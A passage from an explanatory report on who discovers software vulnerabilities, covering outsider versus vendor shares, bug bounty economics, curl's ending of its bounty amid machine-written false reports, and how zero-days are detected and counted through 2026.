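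Security Explorations, a research firm that had reported many flaws to Oracle, then checked the claim against Oracle's patch announcements. Its *Oracle CSO numbers, security hygiene and fixes at the same time* (2015) counts 2,210 flaws fixed between January 2010 and July 2015 and 485 credits to outside parties. If each credited party found only one flaw, outsiders found 22%. The same method gives 38% for Java (118 of 309) between March 2010 and June 2013. Many of those credited probably found more than one flaw, which would raise the shares, although two parties may sometimes have been credited for the same one.

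The firm's founder, Adam Gowdiak, concluded that Oracle's percentages had no basis in real data. He reasoned that if the published flaws were only the 13% that outsiders had found, Oracle must have found some 17,000 itself, about twice the number of CVE identifiers for Microsoft, IBM, HP and Apple combined. But if Davidson was also counting flaws that Oracle fixed before release, which normally get no CVE record, the 87% figure could have been accurate without showing who finds the flaws in released products.

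Microsoft publicly thanks outside researchers, but the share of vulnerabilities they report cannot be calculated from its acknowledgements. Microsoft's *Inside the MSRC* (2018) lists separate acknowledgements for flaws that qualify for a CVE record, for online services and for bounties, and one submission can appear under more than one. MacSurfer's *Microsoft's silent, secret security updates* (November 2014) describes credits that went almost entirely to outsiders, so counting them would have given an outside share close to 100%. It also notes that Microsoft's bulletin described one serious flaw as "privately reported", while the company's own researchers wrote that they had found it internally.

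### Credits across the CVE catalogue

In the broadest count, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tried to identify the finder of every flaw with a CVE record since January 2024. The official records name a finder for only 43% of them. Mosk raised this to 73% by adding credits from the advisories of 17 vendors, bounty and disclosure programmes, databases of open-source flaws, and the notes that programmers attach to their fixes.

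Some credits are missing because GitHub leaves them out of its records, including all 238 records that *Never Emitted* (2026) examines. Credits that do appear can mislead, because some vendors name their own staff. In ten advisories in GCVE's database, Palo Alto Networks thanks a named employee for a find made "during internal security review". A program that counted every named person as an outsider would miscount all ten. Mosk's method separates names from employers and matches the employers to vendors.

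One part of the data covers 13 large American organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and IBM, from January 2024 to March 2026. Of their 9,246 vulnerabilities, 13% are credited to the vendor's own staff, 34% to individual researchers and 27% to other organisations. The remaining 25% have no named finder. Outsiders therefore found at least 62% if the credits are right. Mosk also tried counting uncredited flaws as internal finds if the vendor listed them in its own advisory, or if they were fixed in the Linux kernel and the notes on the fix named no reporter. That raises the internal share to 25% and leaves 14% unknown, so the outside share lies between 62% and 75%. It could be somewhat lower if some of the people whom vendors credited without an affiliation were employees.

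Products from other non-Chinese vendors account for far more flaws. Outsiders are credited with 73% of these, and the vendor's staff with only 1.5%. A third of these records come from three organisations that specialise in add-ons for the website software WordPress and in small web applications. The makers of such products often have no security team to look for flaws.

### Why the shares differ

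| Set of flaws | Period | Outside share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, all reports | 2008–2022 | 48% | Atefi and colleagues' sorting, including duplicates |
| Firefox, all reports | 2012–2022 | 30% | Same |
| Firefox, flaws in public advisories | 2012–2022 | 35% | Derived from the same data |
| Intel, published flaws | 2019–2024 | 39–57% | Company's counts |
| Cisco, published flaws | About 2013 and later | 33–40% | Company's statements |
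| Fortinet, flaws discovered | 2023 | About 20% | Company's statement |
| Oracle, flaws in patch releases | 2010–2015 | At least 22% | One flaw for each credited party |
| Red Hat, flaws fixed in all products | 2013–2014 | 83% | Source from which Red Hat first heard, including the software's own developers |
| 13 large US organisations | January 2024–March 2026 | 62–75% | Mosk's collection of credits |
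| Other non-Chinese vendors | January 2024–March 2026 | At least 73% | Same |

Open code makes searching easier for outsiders, but it does not by itself mean that they report a high share of the vulnerabilities. Chromium and Firefox are both open, but their outside shares differ by 18 percentage points. The Linux kernel is also open, but according to Mosk the notes on its fixes name a reporter for only a quarter of its CVE records. In the rest, the developer who wrote the fix or a colleague who reviewed it usually found the flaw. Open projects also attract contributors who would count as outsiders at a company, and some of them become maintainers, whose finds count as internal.

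Team size probably matters more. Google and Mozilla run automated tests and employ security staff, while the developer of a small WordPress plugin may learn of a flaw only when an outsider reports it. Outsiders can still report a high share of the flaws in a large team's products if those products attract enough attention.

The effect of bounties is hard to separate from other factors. Cisco, whose outside share is 40% or less, said in eWeek's *Cisco Redefines How It Manages, Communicates Security Issues* that its general philosophy was not to pay for vulnerability reports. Intel's outside share rose as its bounty programme grew. Mozilla also pays bounties, but its outside share is no higher than Cisco's.

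The rules for what gets a CVE record may account for as much of the spread as any difference in who searches, because recording more internal finds lowers the outside share. Cisco says that it publishes medium-severity flaws found by its own staff and that almost no other company in the industry does. In an announcement quoted in tbm's *Risk Report*, Mark Cox of Red Hat's security team said that Red Hat assigns CVE names to flaws it finds internally, while many other vendors do not. The kernel project goes further and assigns CVE numbers to thousands of ordinary bug fixes, most of them by its own developers.

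Such policies also change. Cisco has since announced that it may share less detail about low-risk flaws it finds internally, which could make them harder to count. Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025) commits the company to publishing CVE records for all critical flaws in its cloud services, including those that require no action from customers.

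Outsiders' finds can also be missing from the public record. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examines 500 flaws from bounty reports and project advisories on GitHub that never received a CVE identifier. Two researchers classified the apparent reasons. Some maintainers focused on releasing a fix and never requested an identifier, while others cited factors that the CVE rules do not recognise, such as whether a patch existed. Whether an outsider's find entered the public record could depend on how much the maintainer knew about the CVE process.

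For a large vendor that searches its own products and publishes what it finds, a reasonable estimate is that outsiders reported about 30% to 75% of the published flaws before 2026. The browsers, Intel, Cisco and Mosk's 13 organisations all fall within that range, and Chromium, the largest set that researchers have sorted report by report, is near the middle. Fortinet's 20% is lower, but it may cover a different set of flaws. Across the whole CVE catalogue, outsiders found at least 70% of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, because so many records concern small vendors that do little searching. The number of flaws vendors found themselves rose sharply later in 2026, so both figures are out of date.

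## Bug bounties and why outsiders find what vendors miss

Many of the outside reports in these counts came through bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. The term goes back to 1995, when Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, set aside $50,000 for them. According to *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022), Netscape paid only if the flaw stayed secret. Researchers had embarrassed the company by posting its flaws to a public mailing list, and paying a bounty probably did it less harm than another such post would have. Google started its own programme in 2010 and Facebook in 2011. Smaller firms mostly joined once platforms such as HackerOne offered to run programmes for them.

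### How a report becomes a payment

A bug bounty's scope is the vendor's published list of the products and flaws that qualify for payment. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover almost any security bug that reaches the stable, beta or developer version of the browser, while other vendors name a few websites and exclude everything else. Many vendors also promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues interviewed 24 bounty hunters, 16 of whom considered it risky to work without that promise.

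*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles the reports it receives. Security engineers judge each report's quality and the flaw's severity and impact. They pass real problems to the team responsible for the product and merge those with the same underlying cause. Most reports do not lead to any bug that a product team needs to fix.

Vendors normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a researcher can spend weeks on one and earn nothing because somebody else reported it the day before. This rule is awkward when the earlier report is too vague to use. In January 2024 Google revised Chrome's policy on multiple reports of the same flaw to distinguish reports its engineers can act on from those they cannot.

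The payment depends on what the flaw allows and where it is. Until July 2024, Google's reward table for its websites listed $7,500 for a flaw that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, if the flaw was in an application that could be used to take over a Google account. It listed $100 for the same kind of flaw in a low-priority product from a company Google had bought. Reviewers then adjust the sum, for instance for a well-written report or an attack that works only in unusual conditions.

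The last step, disclosure, often doesn't happen. Wachs collected 124,172 reports that HackerOne listed publicly between 2014 and 2021, and only 9% had public details. HackerOne estimates that these listings cover about a fifth of the reports it handles. The share of all HackerOne reports with public details is probably even lower than 9%, because invitation-only programmes rarely allow publication.

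### What Chrome and Firefox got for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the classic study of what bounties cost, found that over about three years Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties and Mozilla roughly $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties. Flaws that earned bounties made up 28% of those patched in Chrome's security advisories and 24% in Firefox's. These percentages are lower than the shares Atefi and colleagues attribute to outsiders, partly because they exclude flaws that outsiders reported without earning a bounty.

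Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google paid varying amounts that averaged about $1,160. Google got more than two and a half times as many rewarded flaws for nearly the same total cost. Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers* reports the researchers' view that Google's pay scale was more attractive because a few flaws earned a great deal, though most earned little.

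Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared well with hiring staff. Network Computing quotes their assumption that a developer on a browser security team cost $150,000 a year, including overheads. Each programme paid out a little over $190,000 a year, or about 1.3 times that amount. The bounties were better value than hiring unless one more employee would have found at least 130 flaws a year in Chrome or 50 in Firefox. Few people could do that by hand, although someone who built a good automated testing tool might. This comparison leaves out the wages of the staff who read the reports, most of which may be worthless.

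Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found bounties cost-effective for many kinds of companies, using private data from HackerOne. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes, so the finding is not fully independent. HackerOne is also the source for reports that its customers paid out $36 million in 2021 and that the median payment for a critical flaw was around $3,000. Wachs found that ordinary payments were smaller, with a median of $300 and a mean of $1,047 among the 24,091 public reports with a visible cash payment.

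Outsiders, often working in their spare time, can find flaws that a well-funded team missed, even though the team knows the design and can read all of the code. Outsiders may spend more hours searching, or they may have skills, tools or incentives that the team lacks.

### More hours of search

Far more outsiders look for bugs in a popular product than any vendor employs to test it. In 2023 Google paid 632 researchers in 68 countries across all its programmes. Many more searched without success, since Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's main programme never find a valid bug. Google pays nothing for unsuccessful searches, which is a large part of why bounties look cheap compared with salaries.

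*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne from the platform's start in late 2013 to February 2016. The number of rewarded flaws rose in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded flaws. This doesn't prove that recruiting more researchers uncovers more flaws, because a large company has more code to search and also attracts more researchers. The data also record only rewards, so they seem to leave out people who searched and found nothing.

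Most bug bounty researchers find few vulnerabilities individually. In Finifter and colleagues' data, the most common number of rewards among people who earned any was one. Google's main and cloud programmes together received 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers in 2023 and 2024, an average of about two each. A few people find many more. In Maillart and colleagues' data, for any given high number of finds in one programme, about 43 researchers exceeded that number for every one who exceeded ten times that number.

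The way individual researchers' finds tail off suggests that results depend on who is searching as well as on how many hours they spend. If so, a vendor could not get the same results just by hiring more people like those it already employs. This is hard to test directly because nobody records how many hours outsiders spend.

### Different skills and tools

Maillart and colleagues modelled a researcher who keeps looking for flaws in one programme. After each find, the chance of making another is a fixed fraction of what it was before:

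P(k+1) = β × P(k), with β less than 1

Here k is the number of flaws the researcher has already found. The total reward R(k) grows with each find, and may grow faster if later flaws pay more. The expected payoff is U(k) = P(k) × R(k), so continuing is worthwhile only if rewards grow quickly enough to make up for the falling chance of success, P(k).

In the HackerOne data, the frequency of a researcher's kth find within a single programme fell as k to the power −1.85, while total rewards rose as k to the power 1.40, so the expected payoff fell as k to the power −0.45. By a researcher's tenth find, the frequency was 28% of what it had been at the fifth and total rewards were 2.6 times as high, which left the expected payoff at 73%. The measured decline in frequency is steep at first and then flattens, unlike the model's decline by a constant fraction. Across all programmes together, the expected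 payoff rose slightly with each person's finds, as k to the power 0.19. A bounty hunter therefore did better by moving to another company's product than by staying with the first.

Maillart and colleagues argue that each person's skills and habits are suited to finding certain flaws, and that once those are found, the person stops finding new ones. A newcomer with different skills and habits can still find flaws in the same product. They therefore advise vendors to keep recruiting new people instead of working to retain the best performers, and they criticise Uber for using its bounty to choose researchers to hire. By their reasoning, a vendor's permanent staff would also stop finding new flaws.

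The same figures could also mean that people leave before they run out of ideas because a new programme offers easier money. This certainly happened to some extent. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' analysis, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme that month. Researchers later moved around less. Wachs found that those who made at least two reports in a year sent an average of two to three to each company in HackerOne's early years, and nearly four by 2020 and 2021.

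Interviews give more direct evidence about skill. *Hackers vs. Testers* (Votipka et al., 2018) draws on interviews with 25 people who either tested software before release or looked for flaws in it from outside. Both groups described much the same process but got different results. The paper attributes this mainly to experience, which had given the two groups different knowledge of security. This is encouraging for vendors, since they can train testers. However, the explanation rests on a small number of people describing their own work, not on a trial in which both groups searched the same program.

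Bounty hunters can also reuse an attack that worked on one company against another. Of the 24 hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 18 learned from published reports, and four said that a flaw reported in one programme can sometimes be reproduced directly in another. A tester who works on a single product all year has fewer chances to do this. Tools built for many companies' products can also help. Codenomicon's researchers found Heartbleed while extending testing software they had built for this purpose. The browser records fit this explanation, since outsiders and staff reported somewhat different mixes of flaws.

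### Different incentives

A bounty hunter earns money only by finding flaws, whereas a developer's main job is usually to release a working product and a tester has a list of features to check by a deadline. The best evidence that this incentive matters comes from July 2024, when Google raised its rewards for the first time in about a decade. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive services rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Google Research, compared the flaws reported in the 18 months before the change with those reported in the six months after.

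| Google's main and cloud programmes | January 2023–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities per month | About 37 | About 50 |
| In the most sensitive services, per month | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| With reports of exceptional quality, per month | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Average payment in the most sensitive services | $7,417 | $16,626 |

The tenfold rise in the second row is from about six flaws in 18 months to about 20 in six months. These counts are small, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but it is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers who had taken part before rewards rose found more of these flaws than they had in the previous six months. Presumably they could have found them earlier but had been looking for easier ones. The higher rewards also attracted a few very productive newcomers, though the total number of people joining changed little.

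The effect on the overall number of flaws is less clear. Google launched a separate cloud bounty in October 2024, and when the researchers left out cloud products, the overall increase disappeared, although the increase in the most serious flaws remained. Even with cloud products included, doubling payments was associated with only about 20% more flaws. Agyemang, summarising Sridhar and Ng's results from HackerOne, gives a similar figure of 10% to 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that many reporters come across flaws during other work and would report them for any reasonable sum, while a smaller number search for a living and choose the targets that pay more.

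Bounty hunters' own accounts agree with this fairly well. Akgul and colleagues asked 159 of them to rate the benefits of the work, then used the ratings to calculate scores that give the chance of a hunter preferring one benefit to another. Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and reputation 0.048. A hunter would put money above learning only 53% of the time, but above reputation 80% of the time. Most could not have lived on what they earned from bounties. Of the 115 who gave an income, 90 made less than $30,000 a year from bounties, and 12 made $75,000 or more.

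Money appeared to matter less in HackerOne's own 2019 survey, where about 40% of researchers said they took part to learn and build a career and only 14% for the money. Wachs warns that the sample was not representative. HackerOne also has an interest in presenting bounty hunters to its customers as keen learners.

The evidence for incentives is stronger than the evidence for hours or skills, because Google changed the rewards on a known date and the finds changed soon afterwards. But it shows only that money moves outsiders towards serious flaws. Google's own engineers might have found the same 20 flaws if the company had told them to work on those services. Wang and colleagues call this a major open question, and answering it would take records of internal testing that companies do not publish.

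### Where bounties fall short

Outsiders go where the rewards are, so they leave gaps in what they check. In Maillart and colleagues' data, discoveries peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined, on average, as time to the power −0.4. At that rate, a programme gets about 16% as many discoveries in its hundredth week as in its first. The product may be safer by then, or researchers may have lost interest, and the vendor cannot easily tell which. Google had this problem in August 2012, when outsiders were reporting fewer Chrome flaws. It tripled the minimum bounty to $1,500 and announced a $2 million contest for serious, exploitable flaws (Lemos, 2012).

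A programme's scope may also keep a vendor from learning of a flaw that somebody has already found. Scope was the most important factor, ahead of the reward, when the hunters Akgul and colleagues studied chose a programme, and most of those interviewed preferred a wide scope. One complained that real attackers "don't have scopes, they just hit the target". Two others said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument over whether it was in scope.

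Duplicate reports waste effort, since a second researcher does the same work for nothing and the vendor's staff have to check the same flaw again. But hunters ranked duplicates only fourth among their problems, with slow or missing replies first and disputes over a report's value second. One interviewee said such frustrations made it more tempting to exploit a flaw than to report it.

A vendor might also test less because it expects outsiders to find the flaws. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) model bounty hunters and attackers racing to find the serious flaws left in a product. A bounty makes the hunters try harder, so they find more of the flaws first, and each flaw left in the product costs the vendor less on average. Another month of testing is then worth less, so the vendor releases earlier. The researchers caution that real vendors may not behave as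 the model predicts, and they advise using bounties in addition to thorough testing. They offer no evidence on how often vendors do cut back on testing.

Some proposed remedies make bounty work much like ordinary employment. Programmes can invite only proven researchers, pay more for each successive find, or give grants that do not depend on finding anything. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) argues that a vendor doing all this might as well hire a consulting firm to audit its code. Trail of Bits is such a firm, but the point is fair, because an invitation-only programme gives up much of the variety that Maillart and colleagues consider the main advantage of a crowd.

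### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

A bounty pays for valid reports, but people lose almost nothing by sending invalid ones, which language models have made very easy to write. The curl project, whose maintainers began limiting private reports in October 2026, had run a bounty through HackerOne since April 2019. During 2025 a growing number of people sent it "AI slop", long and confident machine-written accounts of flaws that did not exist. Someone on a small team had to read each report closely enough to be sure whether the flaw was real.

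Curl's maintainers tried several defences, according to LWN, a Linux and free software news site. They asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, then announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January. He did not oppose AI-assisted research itself. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites an interview in which he said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

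The project moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time. Fewer reports came in at first, but Stenberg mentioned in his weekly note *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that slop had already reached the new inbox. He conceded in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move was a mistake, and from 1 March curl took reports through HackerOne again, still without paying for them.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem in the reports that followed, although almost every one involved AI to some degree. According to *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, reports were by then arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. Of the seven that came in that week, the team confirmed one as a vulnerability. Many of the project's other reports described real bugs with no security consequences or pointed out unclear documentation.

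The end of the payments may not explain the better reports, because AI tools were improving quickly in the same months and the project changed platforms twice. The number of reports doubled with no money on offer, which fits the finding that most reporters respond only weakly to the size of the bounty. The increase also gave the maintainers more to read, and a competent report of a harmless bug can take longer to dismiss than an obviously false one.

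## Vulnerabilities that attackers find first

Bounty hunters have to report a flaw to the vendor to get paid, while attackers usually profit from one only as long as the vendor doesn't know about it. Attackers' discoveries therefore become public only when somebody catches an attack or recovers the tools behind it, so every count of zero-days is a minimum.

### How zero-days come to light

Incident responders discover many zero-days while investigating break-ins. They start from stolen data or an unfamiliar program and work back to how the intruder got in. If the machine had every available update, the intruder may have used a flaw that nobody had fixed. rfxn's *CVE-2026-41940 (cPanel/WHM SessionScribe)* (2026) reconstructs a campaign that used such a flaw in cPanel, software that hosting companies use to manage websites. The flaw was disclosed privately on 28 April 2026 and its CVE record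 appeared the next day, but the first known probe dates from 11 April. At least one server has a trace from four months before the CVE record, and rfxn treats that trace as a lead to investigate.

Criminals sometimes reveal a break-in themselves. In September 2025 a group using the name CL0P began emailing executives at many companies, saying it had stolen data from their Oracle E-Business Suite systems, which hold business records. Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), traces the exploitation back to at least 9 August, weeks before a patch existed, and reports suspicious activity from 10 July. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid. If these intruders had only wanted to read the data, the flaw might have stayed secret for much longer.

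Crash reports can also reveal attacks, because a failed exploit often crashes the program and many programs send crash reports to their makers. In 2008 Microsoft's engineers noticed an odd group of Windows crashes in these reports, worked out that someone was attacking an unknown flaw, and issued an emergency fix. The Conficker worm later spread through the same flaw to machines without the update.

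Defenders also capture exploits with decoys, which look like ordinary servers but exist to record attacks. Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix systems before the flaw was publicly disclosed, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*. On 17 October 2026, the network recorded an attempt to exploit two flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, four days before their disclosure. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, notes that the flaws were then under embargo, meaning those who knew of them were keeping quiet until an agreed date. If the sender was an attacker, the case probably fits Google's definition of a zero-day. But somebody else had already reported the flaws, so the case does not show that an attacker found them first.

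A phone infected with spyware can still hold the exploit that installed it. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found files that had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Apple's software to install the Pegasus spyware. Apple released a fix within a week of receiving the report. Finding a flaw this way depends on the victim suspecting an infection and knowing whom to ask for help.

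Attackers who choose their targets carefully can avoid most of these methods. A decoy catches people who scan the internet widely but is unlikely to catch someone who attacks a single ministry. Detection also varies by product. Companies run monitoring software on their laptops and servers, but most routers, firewalls and other "edge devices" between a company's network and the internet cannot run it. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025, but for this reason they think the real number is higher. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the year's zero-days, a historic low. The analysts take this as a sign that browsers have become harder to attack, but also think attackers have become better at hiding.

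### Google's yearly counts

Google counts 100 zero-days for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. It first published totals of 97 for 2023 and 75 for 2024, then raised them as investigators discovered more past incidents. The 2025 total covers what Google knew by 31 December 2025, so it may rise too.

A flaw is counted in the year it is disclosed, which can be later than the year attackers began using it. One of the 2025 zero-days was in software for the graphics chips in many Android phones. Google saw attackers combine it with two flaws whose identifiers date from 2023 and 2024 in a chain, a series of exploits in which each one makes the next possible. The attackers may have had the 2025 flaw for a year or more before its disclosure, or they may have been attacking phones that lacked the updates for the two older flaws.

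Exploit chains also make the total harder to interpret. Breaking into a modern phone can take three or more flaws, and each counts as a separate zero-day. Researchers recovered more complete chains in 2025 than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only one of the flaws. Charrier and colleagues give both facts as reasons why mobile zero-days rose from 9 to 15, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean there were more attacks on phones.

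| Zero-days, by year of disclosure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Operating systems, including mobile | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Mobile operating systems | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Used by Chinese state-linked espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Used by financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Of the 90 zero-days in 2025, 43 affected enterprise products, the software and equipment organisations buy to run their networks and business. Both the number and the share (48%) were the highest Google had recorded. Of the 43, 21 were in security and networking products. An attacker who controls a company's firewall can get into the rest of its network and is unlikely to trigger any monitoring there. The other 47 zero-days affected products for individual users, mainly operating systems.

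Large technology companies had the most zero-days, because so many people use their phones, browsers and desktop systems. Security vendors came next. Google names Cisco and Fortinet as frequent targets, along with Ivanti and VMware, whose products give staff remote access or run many virtual computers on one machine. Twenty vendors had one zero-day each, and the remaining 70 zero-days affected vendors with at least two during the year.

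Google could name a type of attacker for only some of the 90 zero-days. Among those, commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments, accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups for the first time since Google began tracking them. China's groups remained the most active state groups. Google attributed no zero-days to North Korea, down from five in 2024. Financially motivated groups used nine, and two of those led to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

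The ranking of attackers is less reliable than the ranking of targets. Google has studied spyware companies for years, so it is more likely to recognise their attacks than those of a group nobody has studied. Exploits also spread between groups. In July 2025, at least two Russian groups were using the same flaw in WinRAR, a program for compressing files, before a fix was available. If one of them found it, the other presumably bought or copied it, so the number of groups using zero-days overstates how many can find them.

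### The rise in 2026

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published figures that cover both n-days and zero-days. Markovic reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages for zero-days, and the n-day figures below are the totals minus the zero-days.

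| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | About 8 | About 11 |
| N-days per month | About 3 | About 7 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |

Google attributes the growth to attackers' rapid use of published flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as quoted by Greig. The averages only partly support this. The monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about seven, of which roughly four were n-days and three were zero-days. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, an increase of nearly 40%, though Mascellino calls it marginal.

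Much of that increase came in August, when Google counted 22 zero-days. The other seven months averaged about nine. The August figure could be the start of a trend, or several investigations may have happened to end that month. Better detection would also raise the count, even if attackers found no more zero-days than before.

These figures appear to cover the same kind of flaw, which they must for the comparison to make sense. A chart in Google's report splits each month's exploited flaws into zero-days and n-days, so the 141 includes the zero-days. The 90 zero-days in the annual review average 7.5 a month, which rounds to the September report's eight.

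The 141 also seem to be limited to flaws disclosed in the same eight months. Greig describes them as both disclosed and exploited in that period, and Google's figures are consistent with this. Markovic reports that Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. If the 141 are those exploited flaws, Google counted about 61,000 disclosures, an average of 7,600 a month. That average is plausible because it is about midway between Google's counts for January and August.

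The limit leaves out old flaws, so the 141 would not include a flaw from 2022 that attackers first exploited in March 2026. The 0.23% is also provisional, because attackers had only had days or weeks to exploit the flaws that vendors disclosed in August.

### The share that attackers find first

In Google's data, roughly two-thirds of exploited flaws were zero-days, meaning attackers used them before users could install a fix. In 2025, 90 of the 127 exploited flaws (71%) were zero-days. For 2026, 11 zero-days a month over eight months gives about 88, or 62% of the 141 exploited flaws.

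The attacker-first fraction, which counts only flaws that attackers found first, could be higher or lower than this. Some zero-days were already in a vendor's queue, as the PHP flaws were, and removing them would lower the fraction. Adding the old flaws that Google's count omits would lower it further. Counting undetected attacks would probably raise it. Defenders know what an attack on a flaw looks like once the flaw is public, so they probably miss a larger share of zero-day attacks than of n-day attacks.

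The choice of data matters even more. The security company VulnCheck collects reports of exploitation from many more sources than Google does. It listed 768 flaws as exploited for the first time in 2024, and 23.6% of them (about 181) had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record appeared. That is more than twice the 78 zero-days Google counted that year, but a much smaller share of the exploited flaws than in Google's data. VulnCheck's list includes many attacks on old flaws and little-known products, while Google's analysts concentrate on serious intrusions. A fair range for the share of known exploited flaws that attackers found first is therefore a quarter to three-quarters, with the higher values applying to the attacks that Google investigates.

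Both sources' counts are less than 0.5% of all published flaws. Google's count of 90 zero-days for 2025 was 0.19% of that year's 48,150 CVE records, and its count of about 88 for 2026 was 0.14% of about 61,000. The share fell because vendors and researchers published many more flaws. VulnCheck's count of 181 for 2024 was about 0.45% of roughly 40,000 records.

It is fairly safe to say that attackers find only a small share of all flaws, even allowing for undetected zero-days. If nine zero-days went unnoticed for each one Google counted in 2025, attackers would have been first to 900 flaws, still only about 2% of all those found after release. But the zero-day share of exploited flaws would rise from 71% to 96%, so any precise figure for that share depends on how many attacks went undetected.

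Even a small share of flaws can do a great deal of damage, because an attacker needs only one working flaw in a product the victim uses. Attackers are also selective, since most flaws in the CVE catalogue would be of little use in a serious intrusion.

### How long attackers have a flaw to themselves

The best-known measurement of how long zero-day attacks last comes from Bilge and Dumitraș's 2012 paper, *Before We Knew It*. They used records of when each program file first appeared on 11 million Windows computers running Symantec security software. They then checked whether any malicious file that exploited a known flaw had appeared on a computer before the flaw was publicly disclosed.

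One study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously identified as zero-days. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and for 312 days on average. Most reached few computers during that time. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000 as other attackers began exploiting the same flaws.

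The 11 new cases show how incomplete a count can be even years later. The method could also find only attacks that placed a file on the computer, and only if Symantec later recognised that file as malicious, so the average of 312 days leaves out any attack that nobody identified. The sample is also small and old and covers only Windows machines, so it is weak evidence of how long attackers can use a flaw in a firewall or a phone today.

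In some recent cases the period was much shorter. The first known probe of cPanel came 17 days before the private disclosure, and the known exploitation of Oracle's software began less than two months before the extortion emails. Both campaigns hit many victims, which made discovery more likely. A group that uses a flaw against a few carefully chosen people can expect it to stay undiscovered for longer.

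Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, publishes a related figure called mean time-to-exploit, which is the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw. The average fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023, and has since gone below zero. A flaw has a negative value if attackers exploited it before the patch was released.

One long-running zero-day can make the average negative even when attackers exploited most of the flaws only after their patches came out. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 10 and 20 days after theirs, the mean is minus 10 days. The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which have no known exploitation, so it does not measure how long an administrator has to install a typical update. The delay for n-days alone is more useful for that, such as the four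 days attackers took to start using the BeyondTrust flaw.

### Zero-days that repeat old flaws

Attackers sometimes exploit variants of flaws that somebody has already reported. Google's Project Zero team found that 17 of the 41 zero-days it knew of from 2022 were such variants. The team had found 9 out of 18 for the first half of that year and about a quarter for 2020.

A variant arises in two main ways. The vendor may fix only the case a researcher reported and leave the underlying mistake, which an attacker can then reach by a slightly different route. Or the vendor may fix the mistake completely in one place but leave it elsewhere in the code. An attacker who studies old fixes can find both kinds with much less work than by searching from scratch.

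For about 40% of the zero-days in Project Zero's sample, the vendor already had a report of a closely related flaw, and its staff could have searched for others like it. The fact that an attacker found a flaw first is therefore weaker evidence that only an attacker could have found it. The percentage may be somewhat lower for zero-days in general, because investigators more easily recognise an attack that resembles a flaw they already know.

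Google's review of 2025 suggests that simple mistakes also remain common. In security and networking products, Charrier and colleagues often found programs that did not check the data they received or confirm that a user had permission. They consider these mistakes fixable with proper programming standards. They found design flaws harder for vendors to detect, because the software works as its designers intended and tests therefore report no errors.

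The same review describes one way attackers could gain an advantage over outside researchers. In 2025, a group of Chinese spies broke into technology companies and stole intellectual property, which may have included source code and internal development documents. Such material would let the group look for new flaws in the companies' products with much of the knowledge that the vendors' staff have.

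### Zero-days that attackers found with AI

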